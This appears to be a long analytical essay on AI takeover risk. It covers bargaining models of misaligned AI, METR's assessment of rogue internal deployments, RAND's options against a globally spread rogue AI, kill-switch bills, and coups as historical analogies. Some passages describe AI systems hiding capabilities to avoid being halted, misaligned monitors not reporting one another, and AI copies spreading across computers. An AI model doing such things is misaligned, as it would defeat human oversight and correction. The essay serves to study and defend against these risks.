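The human payoff is 1 − *e*^(−*sx*), where *x* is the human share of resources and *s* is how productive resources are when humans hold them. Before AI, humans had all the resources (*x* = 1) and *s* was 1, so their payoff was about 0.63. If AI makes resources ten times as productive, a share of 0.1 gives humans the same payoff, because 10 × 0.1 = 1.

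But bargaining guarantees humans only what they would get without a deal, which could be less than 0.63. They might lose a war, or the AI system might outbid them for land and energy. If *δ* is 0.4, their payoff without a deal is 0.6 × 0.63, or about 0.38. Both sides could then accept a deal that gave humans 0.45, which would still leave them worse off than if AI had never existed. Barnett's reply about extortion doesn't rule this out, since the economy can grow enormously while all the new wealth goes to the AI system.

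### How much independence trade can survive

Suppose the AI system doesn't care about people at all (*α* = 0). If it takes everything, it produces *κθ*. If it leaves humans a share *x* that is large enough to keep them working, it produces *κ*(1 − *x*). It will therefore pay humans only if 1 − *x* is greater than *θ*, so the most it will give them is 1 − *θ*. That has to cover both the share that sustains human work and the share that makes humans as well off as before:

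*θ* < 1 − max(*x̄*, *x*ₕ)

Suppose *x̄* is 0.05 and *x*ₕ is 0.1. Trade can then protect people until the AI system is 90% independent:

| Independence (*θ*) | Most it would give humans | Enough for humans to be as well off as before? |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | Yes |
| 85% | 15% | Yes |
| 95% | 5% | No |

The condition does not depend on how capable the AI system is, because capability cancels out. A highly capable system may have good reason to pay people well if it relies on chip factories run by people, while a much less capable one that can run its own factories may have no such reason. Mohseni therefore recommends monitoring how much AI systems still depend on people for labour, chips and electricity, as well as how capable they are.

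Meeting the condition makes a good deal possible but doesn't ensure that people get one. An AI system with nearly all the bargaining power would give people only enough to keep them working. In this example that is a 5% share, for a payoff of about 0.39. People would accept because they would get only 0.38 without a deal, but their payoff would be far below 0.63 even if the system depended on them completely. Across the 16,384 combinations of values Mohseni tried, the condition held in 62%, but trade left both sides better off in only 37%. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose, so they aren't probabilities. Competition between AI systems for human partners would raise the human share, but never above 1 − *θ*.

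People can also protect themselves by being able to hurt the AI system. If they can destroy a share *γ* of its potential output, the most it will give them is 1 − *θ* + *γ*. At full independence only *γ* is left, so in the example people would have to be able to destroy more than 10% of that output. This gets harder as the system grows. If people could destroy 30% of its output today, and its output then rose tenfold while their weapons stayed the same, they could destroy only 3%. A system that gave people a share only because of this threat would be better off without people, so it would have a strong reason to remove the threat.

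### How much it would have to care

Once an AI system needs nothing from people and has nothing to fear from them, they depend on its alignment. Leaving humans the share *x*ₕ costs it *κx*ₕ of its own output and gives humans a payoff of 0.63. It would do this only if it put enough weight on that payoff:

*α* > *κx*ₕ ÷ (*κx*ₕ + 0.63)

With *x*ₕ at 0.1, the required alignment is at least 61% for a capability of 10, 94% for 100 and 99.4% for 1,000. The exact percentages depend on how one measures the two payoffs and have no meaning on their own, but the requirement approaches 100% as capability grows, because a more capable system gives up more with each unit of resources it leaves to people.

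This result holds only if the AI system's goal is insatiable, so that the value it gets from an extra unit of resources keeps growing relative to what people get from it. Mohseni accepts that this assumption may be false. Among simulated cases where independence, bargaining power and human losses from conflict were all high, the median required alignment was 0.98 if the value of the system's goal grew with its capability. If that value didn't grow, the median was 0.51 and no case required near-perfect alignment.

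He also agrees with Barnett that an AI system with a bounded goal has little reason to harm people who want only to consume. But people may also want to be able to correct the system, which would require it to give up much more. Let *c* be the weight people put on control, *ρ* the chance that they would use full control to correct the system, and *g* the value the system gets from its goal. Under some further assumptions, humans are better off than before only if *α* is at least *ρg* ÷ (*ρg* + *c*). With *c* = 0.5 and *g* = 1, this threshold is 50% if *ρ* is 0.5 and 64% if *ρ* is 0.9. The system therefore has to care more about people to accept human oversight that works better.

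The model's result about control bears most directly on disempowerment. It means that even a system with modest needs might not leave people in charge. Most of the other results concern how well people live, which they can do without having any control.

### Stopping before it is too late

People could avoid all this by halting development while AI systems still needed them. The commitment problem then returns, since a system can't credibly promise to be generous once it is independent. In one of Mohseni's examples, humans halted development in 65% of the possible later situations when the AI system's alignment was zero and in 86% when it was 0.8, even though some deal would have made both sides better off. They halted more often with the partly aligned system because it had treated them so well in the first period that they had more to lose by going on. Unnecessary halts disappeared only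 when alignment reached about 0.998.

Mohseni advises against a rule that halts AI systems for their capability alone, because it can give even aligned systems a reason to hide their abilities. Suppose highly capable systems are fairly rare, and people would halt any system they knew to be highly capable. Such a system, if it would gain 10 from continued development and has a 60% chance of getting caught hiding its abilities, will hide them if it loses less than 0.4 × 10 = 4 by doing so. Since an aligned system would do the same, getting caught wouldn't show that a system was misaligned.

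### Many AI systems and many people

An AI system that leaves resources to people has fewer to spend on growth. Suppose aligned systems give people 10% of their resources, misaligned ones give nothing, and each kind grows in proportion to what it keeps. Misaligned systems will spread unless they expect to lose at least 10% through sanctions. Inspectors could confiscate their resources, developers could retire them, or customers could leave. If monitors catch half the misaligned systems and take 30% of what they have, the average loss is 15%, which is enough to stop the spread. If monitors catch only a quarter, the average loss is 7.5%, and the misaligned systems take over.

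Monitoring works less well if the monitors are AI systems from the same population, because the misaligned ones won't report each other. With the same initial 50% detection rate, the aligned systems win if fewer than a third of all systems are misaligned and lose if more than a third are. The monitors should therefore come from outside the population they watch. In another version of the model, all the systems care about people, but each would rather another system provided for them. The most generous systems do so, grow more slowly and gradually lose influence. One well-aligned system is therefore not enough to protect people if its rivals care much less about them.

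Some groups of humans would have much more bargaining power than others. If an AI system needs electricians and can hire them in any of ten countries, the countries will undercut one another until each gets no more than it would without a deal. People have leverage only if they control something the system can't get elsewhere. In an example from Mohseni, 5% of the population controls the supply of computing. This group stays better off than before AI until the system is 92% independent, even if the system isn't aligned at all. When the system is 50% independent, everyone else stays better off only if its alignment is at least 0.81. The gap comes from his assumptions that other people have less bargaining power and would lose more in a conflict, but both seem realistic. Coexistence could therefore look stable to people at a chip company and still be disastrous for most others.

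### Mitochondria, horses and judges

Some very unequal partnerships in nature have lasted for an extremely long time, such as the one between mitochondria and the much larger cells they supply with energy. Mohseni argues that the weaker partners survive because the stronger one still needs them or controls how they reproduce. One single-celled organism lost its mitochondria after acquiring another way to do their essential work. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Other domesticated animals have done better, but people living on those terms would have lost control of their future.

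A more serious objection is that growth could greatly reduce the share of resources people need. In the example, a tenfold rise in productivity cut that share to 10%, and a thousandfold rise would cut it to 0.1%. Mohseni agrees that this lowers the alignment required. If human productivity rose as fast as the AI system's capability, the requirement would level off below 100%. But a system that cared nothing for people would still gain by taking the last 0.1%. People also need some minimum amount of land, food and energy, however good their technology is.

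He also concedes that an AI system might achieve all its goals without taking anything people have. Then *δ* is 0 and humans keep what they had before, as Barnett expects. This depends on whether the system's goals call for more land, energy and materials.

Laws face a similar difficulty. Rights to trade protect people only while the AI system benefits from trading with them, and that benefit falls to zero as the system becomes independent. Hanson's retired humans would need someone to enforce their property rights against systems much stronger than they are. If the enforcer is another AI system, their protection depends on whether that system cares about people. Laws made while people still have leverage could still bind AI systems for some time, and Mohseni recommends building such commitments early.

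His paper is a preprint, and he assumes rather than shows that more capable AI systems become more independent, harder to hurt and better at bargaining. New tasks that only people can do might keep appearing. If so, his condition could hold indefinitely, and trade could continue to protect people.

### A ruler with a long future

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, reaches a more optimistic conclusion by asking when an AI system far stronger than people and indifferent to them would stop short of taking everything. Mohseni instead compares a peaceful deal with life before AI. Thompson's example is a system that makes paperclips and wants the zinc that people mine.

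If a government can punish theft at a reasonable cost, the system buys the zinc. If the system is too strong to punish but has rivals, it takes only some of the zinc, because people could otherwise move some of their mining to a rival's territory. If people have nowhere to go, the system may still leave them some, because people who lose everything stop producing. The economist Mancur Olson made a similar argument about dictators.

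Suppose the AI system can seize zinc worth 100 this year and only 5 a year afterwards, or tax people at 20 a year forever. Let *d* be how much it values next year's zinc compared with this year's. It chooses taxation if:

20 ÷ (1 − *d*) ≥ 100 + 5*d* ÷ (1 − *d*)

This holds if *d* is at least about 0.84. Thompson expects an AI system to be patient, since it has no natural lifespan. But a system with a 20% chance each year of losing its territory to a rival would have a *d* of at most 0.8, so it would take everything at once. Thompson also warns that training AI systems to care only about the short term may discourage a takeover but would make a system already in power a much crueller ruler.

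In the last case, the AI system has only one chance to steal. People can respond by mining only what they need for themselves, which leaves nothing worth stealing, and the system must pay in advance if it wants more. If trade would eventually be worth 10 to the system and ignoring people is worth 6, the system will pay in advance as long as it values zinc received later at 60% or more of what the zinc would be worth immediately. However, the system in this game can only trade with people, steal from them or ignore them. It can't force them to work, which a human conqueror might try first.

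Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the AI system, they can't leave, and the system is impatient. But their safety also depends on the system needing their output. If it could run the mines itself and get 25 a year, it would seize them immediately, however patient it was. Thompson replies that people might still have a comparative advantage in mining, and that they could bribe a self-sufficient system to do less damage. But it is hard to see what they could offer a system that already had everything it wanted from them.

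Even an AI that looked after the people it ruled would be a poor example of shared power. Thompson writes that an AI system might enslave people and still give them food, healthcare and education, because healthy slaves produce more. He counts this as avoiding the worst outcome. But if nearly everyone were permanently enslaved, Carlsmith's fifth premise would still be true.

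## Feasibility studies: whether people could take back what an AI had seized

People have to bargain with an AI system only if they can't take back what it has seized. Some seizures would be much easier to undo than others. An engineer can cancel a stolen password in a minute, but retaking a factory guarded by armed drones could get people killed.

| What people must do | Who could act | How quickly | What they would lose |
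|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke access | The developer or customer | Minutes | The work the system was doing |
| Cut power to one data centre | Its owner or the electricity company | Minutes to hours | Every service that runs there |
| Recover money | Banks, police and courts | Hours to years | Whatever the system has already spent |
| Remove copies from unknown machines | Owners, security firms and police in many countries | Months to years | The use of many computers during the search |
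| Retake automated factories or weapons | Engineers, police or soldiers | Hours to months | Perhaps the factory, and lives |

The times are rough guesses. Companies cancel passwords every day, but nobody has had to retake a factory from an AI system.

Revoking access works while the system still runs on computers that its developer or customer controls. Cutting the power can work even if the system has changed every password, as long as people control the electricity supply and the backup generators. But a hospital that keeps its records in the same data centre also loses access to them, at least for a while.

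Money is harder to recover once the system has spent it. Suppose an AI system steals $10 million, spends $6 million on renting computers and leaves $4 million in a bank account. A court could freeze the $4 million, but the company that rented out the computers has already provided the service. If the system used the computers to copy itself, recovering all the money wouldn't remove the copies.

A factory can't hide or copy itself, so an unarmed one might be easier to retake than a few hundred copies of an AI on unknown computers. People could cut off its electricity and parts, then wait. Weapons would make this much more dangerous, and a government might decide that the site wasn't worth the deaths. The AI headquarters that Karnofsky describes survives in this way.

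### Small deployments inside AI companies

A misaligned AI system should be easiest to remove at the company that built it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR, which evaluates AI models, studied each company's most capable internal models, their raw reasoning, and confidential information about how the company monitored them.

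METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust. In a June progress report, METR (2026) said the agents couldn't hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation by the company, or keep one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

This is good evidence that a company could have removed its own rogue agents in early 2026 if it noticed them and took them seriously. It is much weaker evidence about copies on a stranger's computers, where the company has no passwords and may not know where to look. The assessment ended on 16 March, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

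METR stands by its conclusions, but the companies had some influence over what the public learned. They could redact confidential information or drop out without anyone announcing it, and METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it considered neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant.

### Copies on other people's computers

Hostile software gives some idea of how hard it would be to remove copies of an AI that had spread more widely. Conficker, a self-spreading program, infected millions of Windows computers from late 2008, although Microsoft had already released a security update against it. A group of companies and researchers blocked most of the internet addresses its makers could have used to send it instructions. This contained much of the danger, but hundreds of thousands of computers still carried Conficker more than five years later.

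In January 2021, police in several countries seized the servers of Emotet, a criminal network of more than a million infected computers. That April, they used the servers to uninstall its malware, but by November criminals were spreading it again.

Copies of an advanced AI system should be easier to find than copies of Conficker in one respect. Conficker could run on an old office computer, but the most capable AI models need scarce, expensive chips that use a lot of electricity. Governments could keep records of where these chips are, and owners would have good reason to check whether something else was using them. This advantage would shrink if smaller models that run on ordinary computers became capable enough to be dangerous.

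AI copies could be harder to remove because they could adapt to the search. People had to write each new version of Conficker and rebuild Emotet, but a capable AI system might do both itself. Arresting the original culprits would not help much.

Suppose people search for copies once a week. Let *f* be the fraction of the copies they remove in each search, and let *g* be the factor by which the survivors multiply before the next one. The number of copies falls only if:

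(1 − *f*) × *g* < 1

| Growth between searches (*g*) | Share people must remove each time (*f*) |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | More than 9% |
| 2 | More than 50% |
| 10 | More than 90% |

Suppose there are 10,000 copies, a weekly search removes 90% of them, and the survivors double before the next search. On average, less than one copy is left after six searches. But the early searches would probably find the most conspicuous copies, leaving those that are harder to find. If *f*, the share removed by each search, fell to 40%, the number of copies would start growing by 20% a week.

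A shortage of suitable chips would help by keeping *g* low. But people would also need to find saved copies of the model's weights, which do nothing in storage but could restart the problem if run.

### RAND's three last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, examines what could be done about an AI system that had already spread around the world or soon would. In the scenario, the system threatens the US government and human well-being so severely that people might accept enormous damage to stop it, and it could survive without human maintainers.

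He chose options that could have a global effect and that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice. These were nuclear explosions in space, a shutdown of the internet, and specialised AI tools to fight the rogue system. For each, he asked what would have to be true for it to work.

Nuclear explosions high above the ground produce electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics. At its strongest, a pulse creates a field of about 50,000 volts per metre, so an antenna one centimetre long could pick up 500 volts. A windowless building with metal siding would reduce this to 50 volts. The large data centres that people would most want to disable may therefore survive, and Vermeer sees no practical way to find out without setting off a real pulse.

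Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the Earth's land, or about 15 million square kilometres, would take roughly 150. The explosions could knock out the electricity and communications that people needed to fight back, while the AI system restored itself from backups. Other countries could also mistake them for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that this approach may not be viable.

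Shutting down the internet could stop copies of an AI from spreading and working together. But the internet has few central points of failure, and the US government would need control of almost all the large networks that carry its traffic, most of which are probably based abroad. The system that turns website names into numerical addresses might be easier to disable, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its main servers have their headquarters in the United States. But saved address records would keep many websites reachable for about a day, and Vermeer doubts that disabling the system would stop a capable AI.

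He thinks it would be impossible to physically disconnect the whole internet in time. There are more than 1,000 exchange points where networks connect and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as private links and satellites. Disabling the busiest connections could disrupt most traffic but would not stop all of it.

An attempt to shut down the internet could do great harm even if it failed. Banks, factories, emergency services, traffic control and armed forces all depend on the internet, and Vermeer expects massive economic damage if they haven't prepared to work without it. At best, the shutdown would only contain the AI system, and people would then have to find and remove every copy without the internet to help them coordinate.

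A shutdown could therefore make eradication harder. Suppose people remove 60% of the copies each week and the remaining copies double, so the total falls by 20% a week. If a shutdown cut the weekly growth factor from 2 to 1.1 but also cut the share searchers could remove to 5%, the total would rise by about 4.5% a week.

Specialised AI tools might do less damage. Vermeer considers "digital vermin", which would copy themselves onto computers and use up the processing power the rogue system needed, and "hunter/killer AI", which would track down and delete the rogue system's copies. The hunter/killer AI would need enough freedom to beat an adaptable opponent, which may conflict with the need to keep it under human control. One important advantage is that people could give it whole data centres, while the rogue system might have to scavenge for computing power.

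Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but calls them highly speculative. He suggests combining several methods and warns that even this might not be enough. He concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI system that has spread worldwide, so countries should prepare joint responses and try to prevent such a crisis.

This is a preliminary study based on existing research. Vermeer ran no experiments and did not estimate the damage in dollars. He left out methods that are too local, such as separating networks or cutting power to data centres, as well as attempts to deter, coerce or persuade the AI system. After a brief look, he also excluded microwave weapons and physical attacks on power stations or computing facilities because they would be hard to scale worldwide.

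The omissions limit what we can learn from the study about bounded outcomes. It gives strong reasons to doubt that people could reverse a seizure after copies of the AI had spread everywhere, but little reason to doubt that they could stop one confined to a single data centre. Vermeer suggests that if authorities can identify specific targets, cutting power to a group of data centres or a region could be much better than a global attack.

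### When to pull the plug

People may hesitate to use even a reliable shutdown if they aren't sure the threat is real. Let *p* be the probability that it is, *w* the probability that the shutdown would stop it, *L* the loss this would prevent and *C* the cost of the shutdown. A shutdown is worth its cost if:

*p* × *w* × *L* > *C*

Here are two examples with invented figures:

| | One data centre | The internet |
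|---|---|---|
| Cost of shutdown (*C*) | $50 million | $1 trillion |
| Loss it would prevent (*L*) | $10 billion | $10 trillion |
| Chance it would work (*w*) | 90% | 20% |
| Minimum probability of a real threat (*p*) | About 0.6% | 50% |

The data centre's operator should be willing to act on a fairly weak suspicion, while a government should need much better evidence before shutting down the internet. Someone who expected permanent disempowerment would put *L* far above $10 trillion and accept a shutdown at much lower odds. But the shutdown must also leave people better able to resist the AI system than before, and Vermeer's main worry about the pulses is that they might not.

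The least disruptive options are available early, when the evidence is likely to be weakest. By the time everyone agrees that the threat is real, only highly disruptive ones may be left. Better backups would help with both problems, because a false alarm does much less harm if a hospital can work for a week without its data centre.

### Warning levels

One way to avoid waiting too long is to decide in advance what counts as a warning. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, adapt a method that intelligence agencies use to detect approaching threats. Their report for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, lists seven behaviours to watch for:

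- scheming
- manipulation
- deception
- self-preservation
- acquiring resources without permission
- pursuing the wrong goal in new situations
- gradual drift in a model's behaviour

They find that all seven behaviours have already appeared in some form, across experiments, academic research and real use. Their scale starts at Level 0, where nobody has observed any of these behaviours. Level 1 covers behaviour seen only in research or controlled tests, Level 2 isolated incidents in real use, and Level 3 a consistent pattern across several incidents. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, several behaviours in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5, corrective measures no longer work and few ways remain to contain large-scale harm.

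The scale could help people agree when to prepare for a shutdown, but its lower levels mostly track where and how often bad behaviour appears rather than how hard it would be to undo. An AI system could have copies on thousands of computers while officials were still treating one strange incident as Level 2. The scale would be more useful with a separate estimate of how long it would take to remove the system and recover what it had taken.

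People also need plans for responding to warnings. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) recommends that developers prepare fast and flexible containment measures, and that governments do more to protect model weights. It also calls for closer coordination between companies, government departments and countries. These measures would matter most before copies of the system spread, while a few organisations could still stop it.

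### The proposed kill switch

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Rep. Ted Lieu introduced in July with Nathaniel Moran, would require large AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful models. A supporter of the bill, quoted by Lieu's office, said that no law guarantees that companies can do this. On 26 November, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that the bill was still in committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the end of the session.

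The bill would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, if the company offered them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security would also consider requiring gradual measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its abilities or moving essential services to a backup.

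The department could order a shutdown after a serious incident. This could be unintended behaviour that killed at least ten people or did at least $100 million of damage, interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment from monitors, or loss of control. The company could appeal, but it would have to obey in the meantime or face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. It would also have to preserve the model's weights to help investigators, so an emergency shutdown would not erase the model.

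Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. That may be reasonable for a system still on the company's own computers, but if the number of copies doubled every week, it would more than quadruple in that time. The shutdown requirement would also do little about copies on computers that the company couldn't control or even find.

Another gap is that the bill excludes incidents during testing, as Broadband Breakfast points out. Yet the breach of the AI company Hugging Face that preceded the bill began while OpenAI was testing an unreleased model. A similar breach might therefore fall outside the department's emergency powers, even if it harmed another company.

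WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes two proposals that could fill some of these gaps. The Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", which could let the government act before a disaster. The Stop Rogue AI Act would ask the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop ways to find and control AI agents. The institute would give organisations guidelines on tracking agents, checking who built them and monitoring what they do, which could make unauthorised copies easier to find.

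## Historical cases: coups, rebellions and conquests

Governments have often had to retake countries from people who seized them, but never from an AI system. Coups, rebellions and conquests are therefore the closest available evidence on how often attempts to seize power fail and whether the losing side stays defeated.

### How often coups succeed

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive. An attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. By this definition, about half of all attempts have succeeded. Voice of America's *By The Numbers* gives totals from a later version of the same data, up to October 2023. Jonathan Powell (not the Powell who modelled preventive war) has since added an attempt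 in Niger on 29 August 2026, and expects to revise the data substantially soon.

The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, keeps a rival count that includes conspiracies as well as open attempts:

| Data | Period | Events | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne, original | 1950–2010 | 457 | 227 | 49.7% |
| Powell and Thyne, as VOA reports them | 1950–October 2023 | 492 | 245 | 49.8% |
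| Cline Center, without conspiracies | 1945–early 2026 | 880 | 472 | 53.6% |
| Cline Center, with conspiracies | 1945–early 2026 | 1,161 | 472 | 40.7% |

Powell and Thyne leave out coup plots and rumours, which are hard to verify and which governments sometimes invent to justify repression. But leaving them out raises the measured success rate, and even the Cline Center can't count plots that nobody discovered.

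The choice of what to count as an attempt would also affect any success rate for AI systems. A forecaster who counted every blocked bank transfer as a failed bid for power would get a much lower rate than one who counted only systems that had openly seized something, even if the two agreed about what happened in every incident.

A failed coup can mean prison or death, so people mostly don't attempt one when their prospects are poor. The 50% success rate therefore describes plotters who usually thought they had a decent chance. The overconfident AI systems in the Leeroy Jenkins simulation would probably succeed less often, and a system that waited until it was 95% sure of winning would probably succeed more often.

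Seven days is a short threshold, so a coup can count as a success and still be reversed. Sierra Leone's 1997 coup counts as one, although a West African force restored the elected government nine months later. The 1991 Soviet coup counts as a failure because the plotters removed Mikhail Gorbachev for only three days. Powell told VOA that when other countries have reversed a coup, they have usually done it within a week or so. After the 2023 coup in Niger, its neighbours imposed sanctions and threatened to invade, but the junta was still in power in August 2026, when soldiers fought its forces for several hours in the capital. According to allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026), the defence ministry then claimed that security forces had regained control.

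All 245 successful coups were also limited to one country, and none led to the plotters ruling the world. A successful coup is therefore more like the AI system's seizure of the port than like human disempowerment.

Coups tend to come in clusters. Powell describes a "coup trap", in which one coup upsets the balance within the army and rivals attempt their own. Mali had no attempts for 20 years and then had four in about a decade, three of which succeeded. If four attempts were independent and each had a 50% chance of success, there would be a 94% chance that at least one succeeded. Countries can escape the trap, however. Nigeria had eight attempts after independence, six of them successful, but has transferred power through elections since 1999.

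### Looking like the winner

A few hundred soldiers can sometimes overthrow a government with an army of tens of thousands. Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power*, which draws on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and data on 471 attempts, explains this as a coordination game, in which each player's best choice depends on what the others do. Most officers want to be on the winning side and must guess which side that will be. According to a review in War on the Rocks, Singh rejects the idea that coups are like battles or violent elections.

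Suppose plotters openly control two army units while ten other commanders watch. The boldest commander will join once he sees two units on the plotters' side, the next once he sees three, and so on up to the most cautious, who needs to see eleven. The first commander joins, which makes three units, so the second joins too, and soon the plotters have all twelve. But if loyal troops retake one of the original two units before anyone has moved, nobody joins, even though the commanders have the same opinion of the president in both cases.

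Plotters can also create this effect by bluffing. They seize a radio or television station and announce that the army has already joined them, which Singh calls "making a fact". According to a review of the book in Australian Outlook, he found a strong link between the plotters' rank and their success. This makes sense, because a general's claim to have the army behind him is easier to believe than a private's.

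A coup attempt in Benin in December 2025 fits this account. About a dozen plotters seized the national television station, occupied a military camp and took the two most senior army officers hostage. Nigeria then sent fighter jets, and the West African regional bloc, ECOWAS, sent troops. *Benin's failed coup*, published by Modern Ghana, argues that this intervention convinced undecided officers that the government would win. Despite the plotters' good start, hardly anyone joined them, and the police arrested only 14 people.

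### Rebellions

Rebels usually lack an army at the start, so winning takes them years rather than days. RAND's *How Insurgencies End* (2010), by Ben Connable and Martin Libicki, found that insurgencies rarely succeed in middle-income and urbanised countries. But weak insurgents won half of the cases that had a clear winner.

RAND studied 89 insurgencies, with a median length of ten years, and found that governments win more often than not in the long run and that their chances may improve slightly with time. This contradicts the common belief that rebels can win just by surviving, although the statistical relationship is weak.

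Outside help makes a much bigger difference. Among the cases with a clear winner, insurgents with a state sponsor won about 67% of the time, while those whose sponsor withdrew completely won 20% of the time. Insurgents also rarely survived without a sanctuary where the government couldn't easily attack them. Connable and Libicki warn that these are correlations. Some sponsors may have left because the insurgents were already losing.

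Government victories can be hard to recognise because the violence usually fades slowly, and an insurgency may be over for years before either side realises it. A defeated group may also split into smaller and more violent ones, as when the Real IRA broke away from the Provisional IRA during the Northern Ireland peace process. Or it may go quiet and return, like the Shining Path in Peru. In the terms used for AI systems, these governments had contained the threat without eradicating it.

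### Three failures that led to something worse

Spain's generals rose against the Republic in July 1936, expecting to win quickly. They took Seville, Zaragoza and Spanish Morocco, but failed in Madrid, Barcelona and Valencia, where loyal police and armed workers defeated them. The Republic kept the capital, most of the industry and the gold reserves. Under Powell and Thyne's definition, this probably counts as a failed coup, because the plotters did not control the national government after a week.

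However, the plotters still held a large part of the country and had the best troops in the army. These troops were stuck in Morocco because sailors on many warships had overthrown their officers and stayed loyal to the Republic. German and Italian aircraft carried thousands of them to the mainland. The civil war lasted until 1939, and Francisco Franco, who had commanded the troops in Morocco, then ruled Spain until he died in 1975. The coup had only partly succeeded, but the rebellion that grew out of it won because the plotters kept some territory and found foreign sponsors.

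In September 1917, General Lavr Kornilov sent troops towards Petrograd, the Russian capital. Historians disagree about whether he was attempting a coup or thought Alexander Kerensky, the head of the Provisional Government, had agreed to the move. Railway workers blocked and diverted the trains, and activists persuaded many of the soldiers to stop. The advance collapsed within days, with very little fighting, and its failure helped the Bolsheviks.

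Some of the help Kerensky needed to defend the capital against Kornilov came from the Bolsheviks. The government had jailed several of their leaders that summer, but now released some of them and allowed workers to arm themselves. The Bolsheviks won majorities in the Petrograd and Moscow soviets, the elected councils of workers and soldiers, and overthrew Kerensky about two months after Kornilov's defeat. A government that gave one AI system control of its networks to hunt down another, as in Vermeer's "hunter/killer" proposal, would take a similar risk.

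The third attempt failed completely, but its leader survived. On 8 November 1923, Adolf Hitler and several hundred armed men surrounded a Munich beer hall and forced three of Bavaria's leaders to promise their support. As soon as they were free, they turned against him. Singh's theory would predict this, since Hitler had only briefly looked like the winner. The next day, police fired on his march through the city and about 20 people died.

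A court convicted Hitler of treason for the 1923 Munich putsch and sentenced him to five years in prison, but he served only about nine months. He then sought power through elections. His party won less than 3% of the vote in 1928, so a reasonable observer could have called the putsch a complete failure. The Depression followed, and in January 1933 the president appointed him chancellor. He used the office to destroy German democracy within months. The lenient sentence didn't make this inevitable, but Hitler could learn from his failure only because he was alive, free and able to lead a party.

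These cases illustrate mechanisms and can't show how often failures lead to something worse. People remember them largely because they turned out so badly.

### A failure that left the government secure

The 1982 coup attempt in Kenya, by contrast, failed. Junior members of the air force seized the radio station and several bases on 1 August and announced that they had overthrown President Daniel arap Moi. But they were of low rank, and most of the army didn't join them. Loyal troops retook the radio station the same day. Moi disbanded the air force, removed suspected opponents and stayed in office for another 20 years.

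In *Failed coups, democratization, and authoritarian entrenchment*, Powell, Smith and Chacha (2019) use Kenya as their main example of how a failed coup can help the leader it was meant to remove. He learns who his opponents are and gains an excuse to get rid of them, including people who had nothing to do with the attempt. They argue that a failed coup usually pushes a country further in the direction it was already going. Kenya had become a one-party state by law less than two months before its coup attempt.

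Thyne and Powell found that a failed coup roughly doubled the chance that a dictatorship would become a democracy within three years. Powell and colleagues later re-examined the cases and found that six of the 13 transitions had also followed a recent successful coup. In several others, an assassin, protesters or parliament had removed the dictator. The same caution applies to the Russian and German cases, since it is easy to credit a failed attempt with whatever happened next.

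Moi's survival was a bounded outcome for his government, but many Kenyans suffered as a result. People could likewise defeat an AI system's attempt to seize power, only for their own government to use the emergency to take powers it never gives back.

### Small forces that won

Daniel Kokotajlo, who doubted that AI systems would give a dramatic warning shot, has cited three conquests as precedents for an AI takeover. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque seized Goa, Malacca and Hormuz between 1510 and 1515 with a few thousand men at most, which gave Portugal control of much of the Indian Ocean's trade.

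Kokotajlo argues that none of these groups was overwhelmingly superior. They had better weapons or ships, more experience of this kind of conquest, and skill at exploiting local politics. An AI system might therefore take over a large region, or the world, with a fairly modest lead over everyone else.

Historians object that this leaves out most of the people who did the fighting. Matthew Restall has argued that Spanish accounts greatly exaggerated the importance of Cortés and Pizarro. Tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other enemies of the Aztecs besieged the capital alongside a small number of Spaniards. Smallpox had already killed a great many defenders, including an emperor. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the previous Inca ruler, and Atahualpa had only just won the civil war that followed.

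The objection about disease is a good one for Mexico and Peru, but it doesn't apply to Afonso, because people around the Indian Ocean had long lived with the same diseases as the Portuguese. The objection about allies is a weaker reply to Kokotajlo. A few hundred Spaniards could not have beaten an empire alone, but he thinks an AI system could also recruit people who hoped to use it against their enemies. The Tlaxcalans had sensible reasons for helping Cortés, but they still came under Spanish rule.

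Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso all succeeded, so we can't estimate the success rate of small expeditions from them, just as we can't estimate the success rate of coups from Franco. Other expeditions failed. In 1528, about 300 Spaniards marched into Florida with Pánfilo de Narváez, and four survived.

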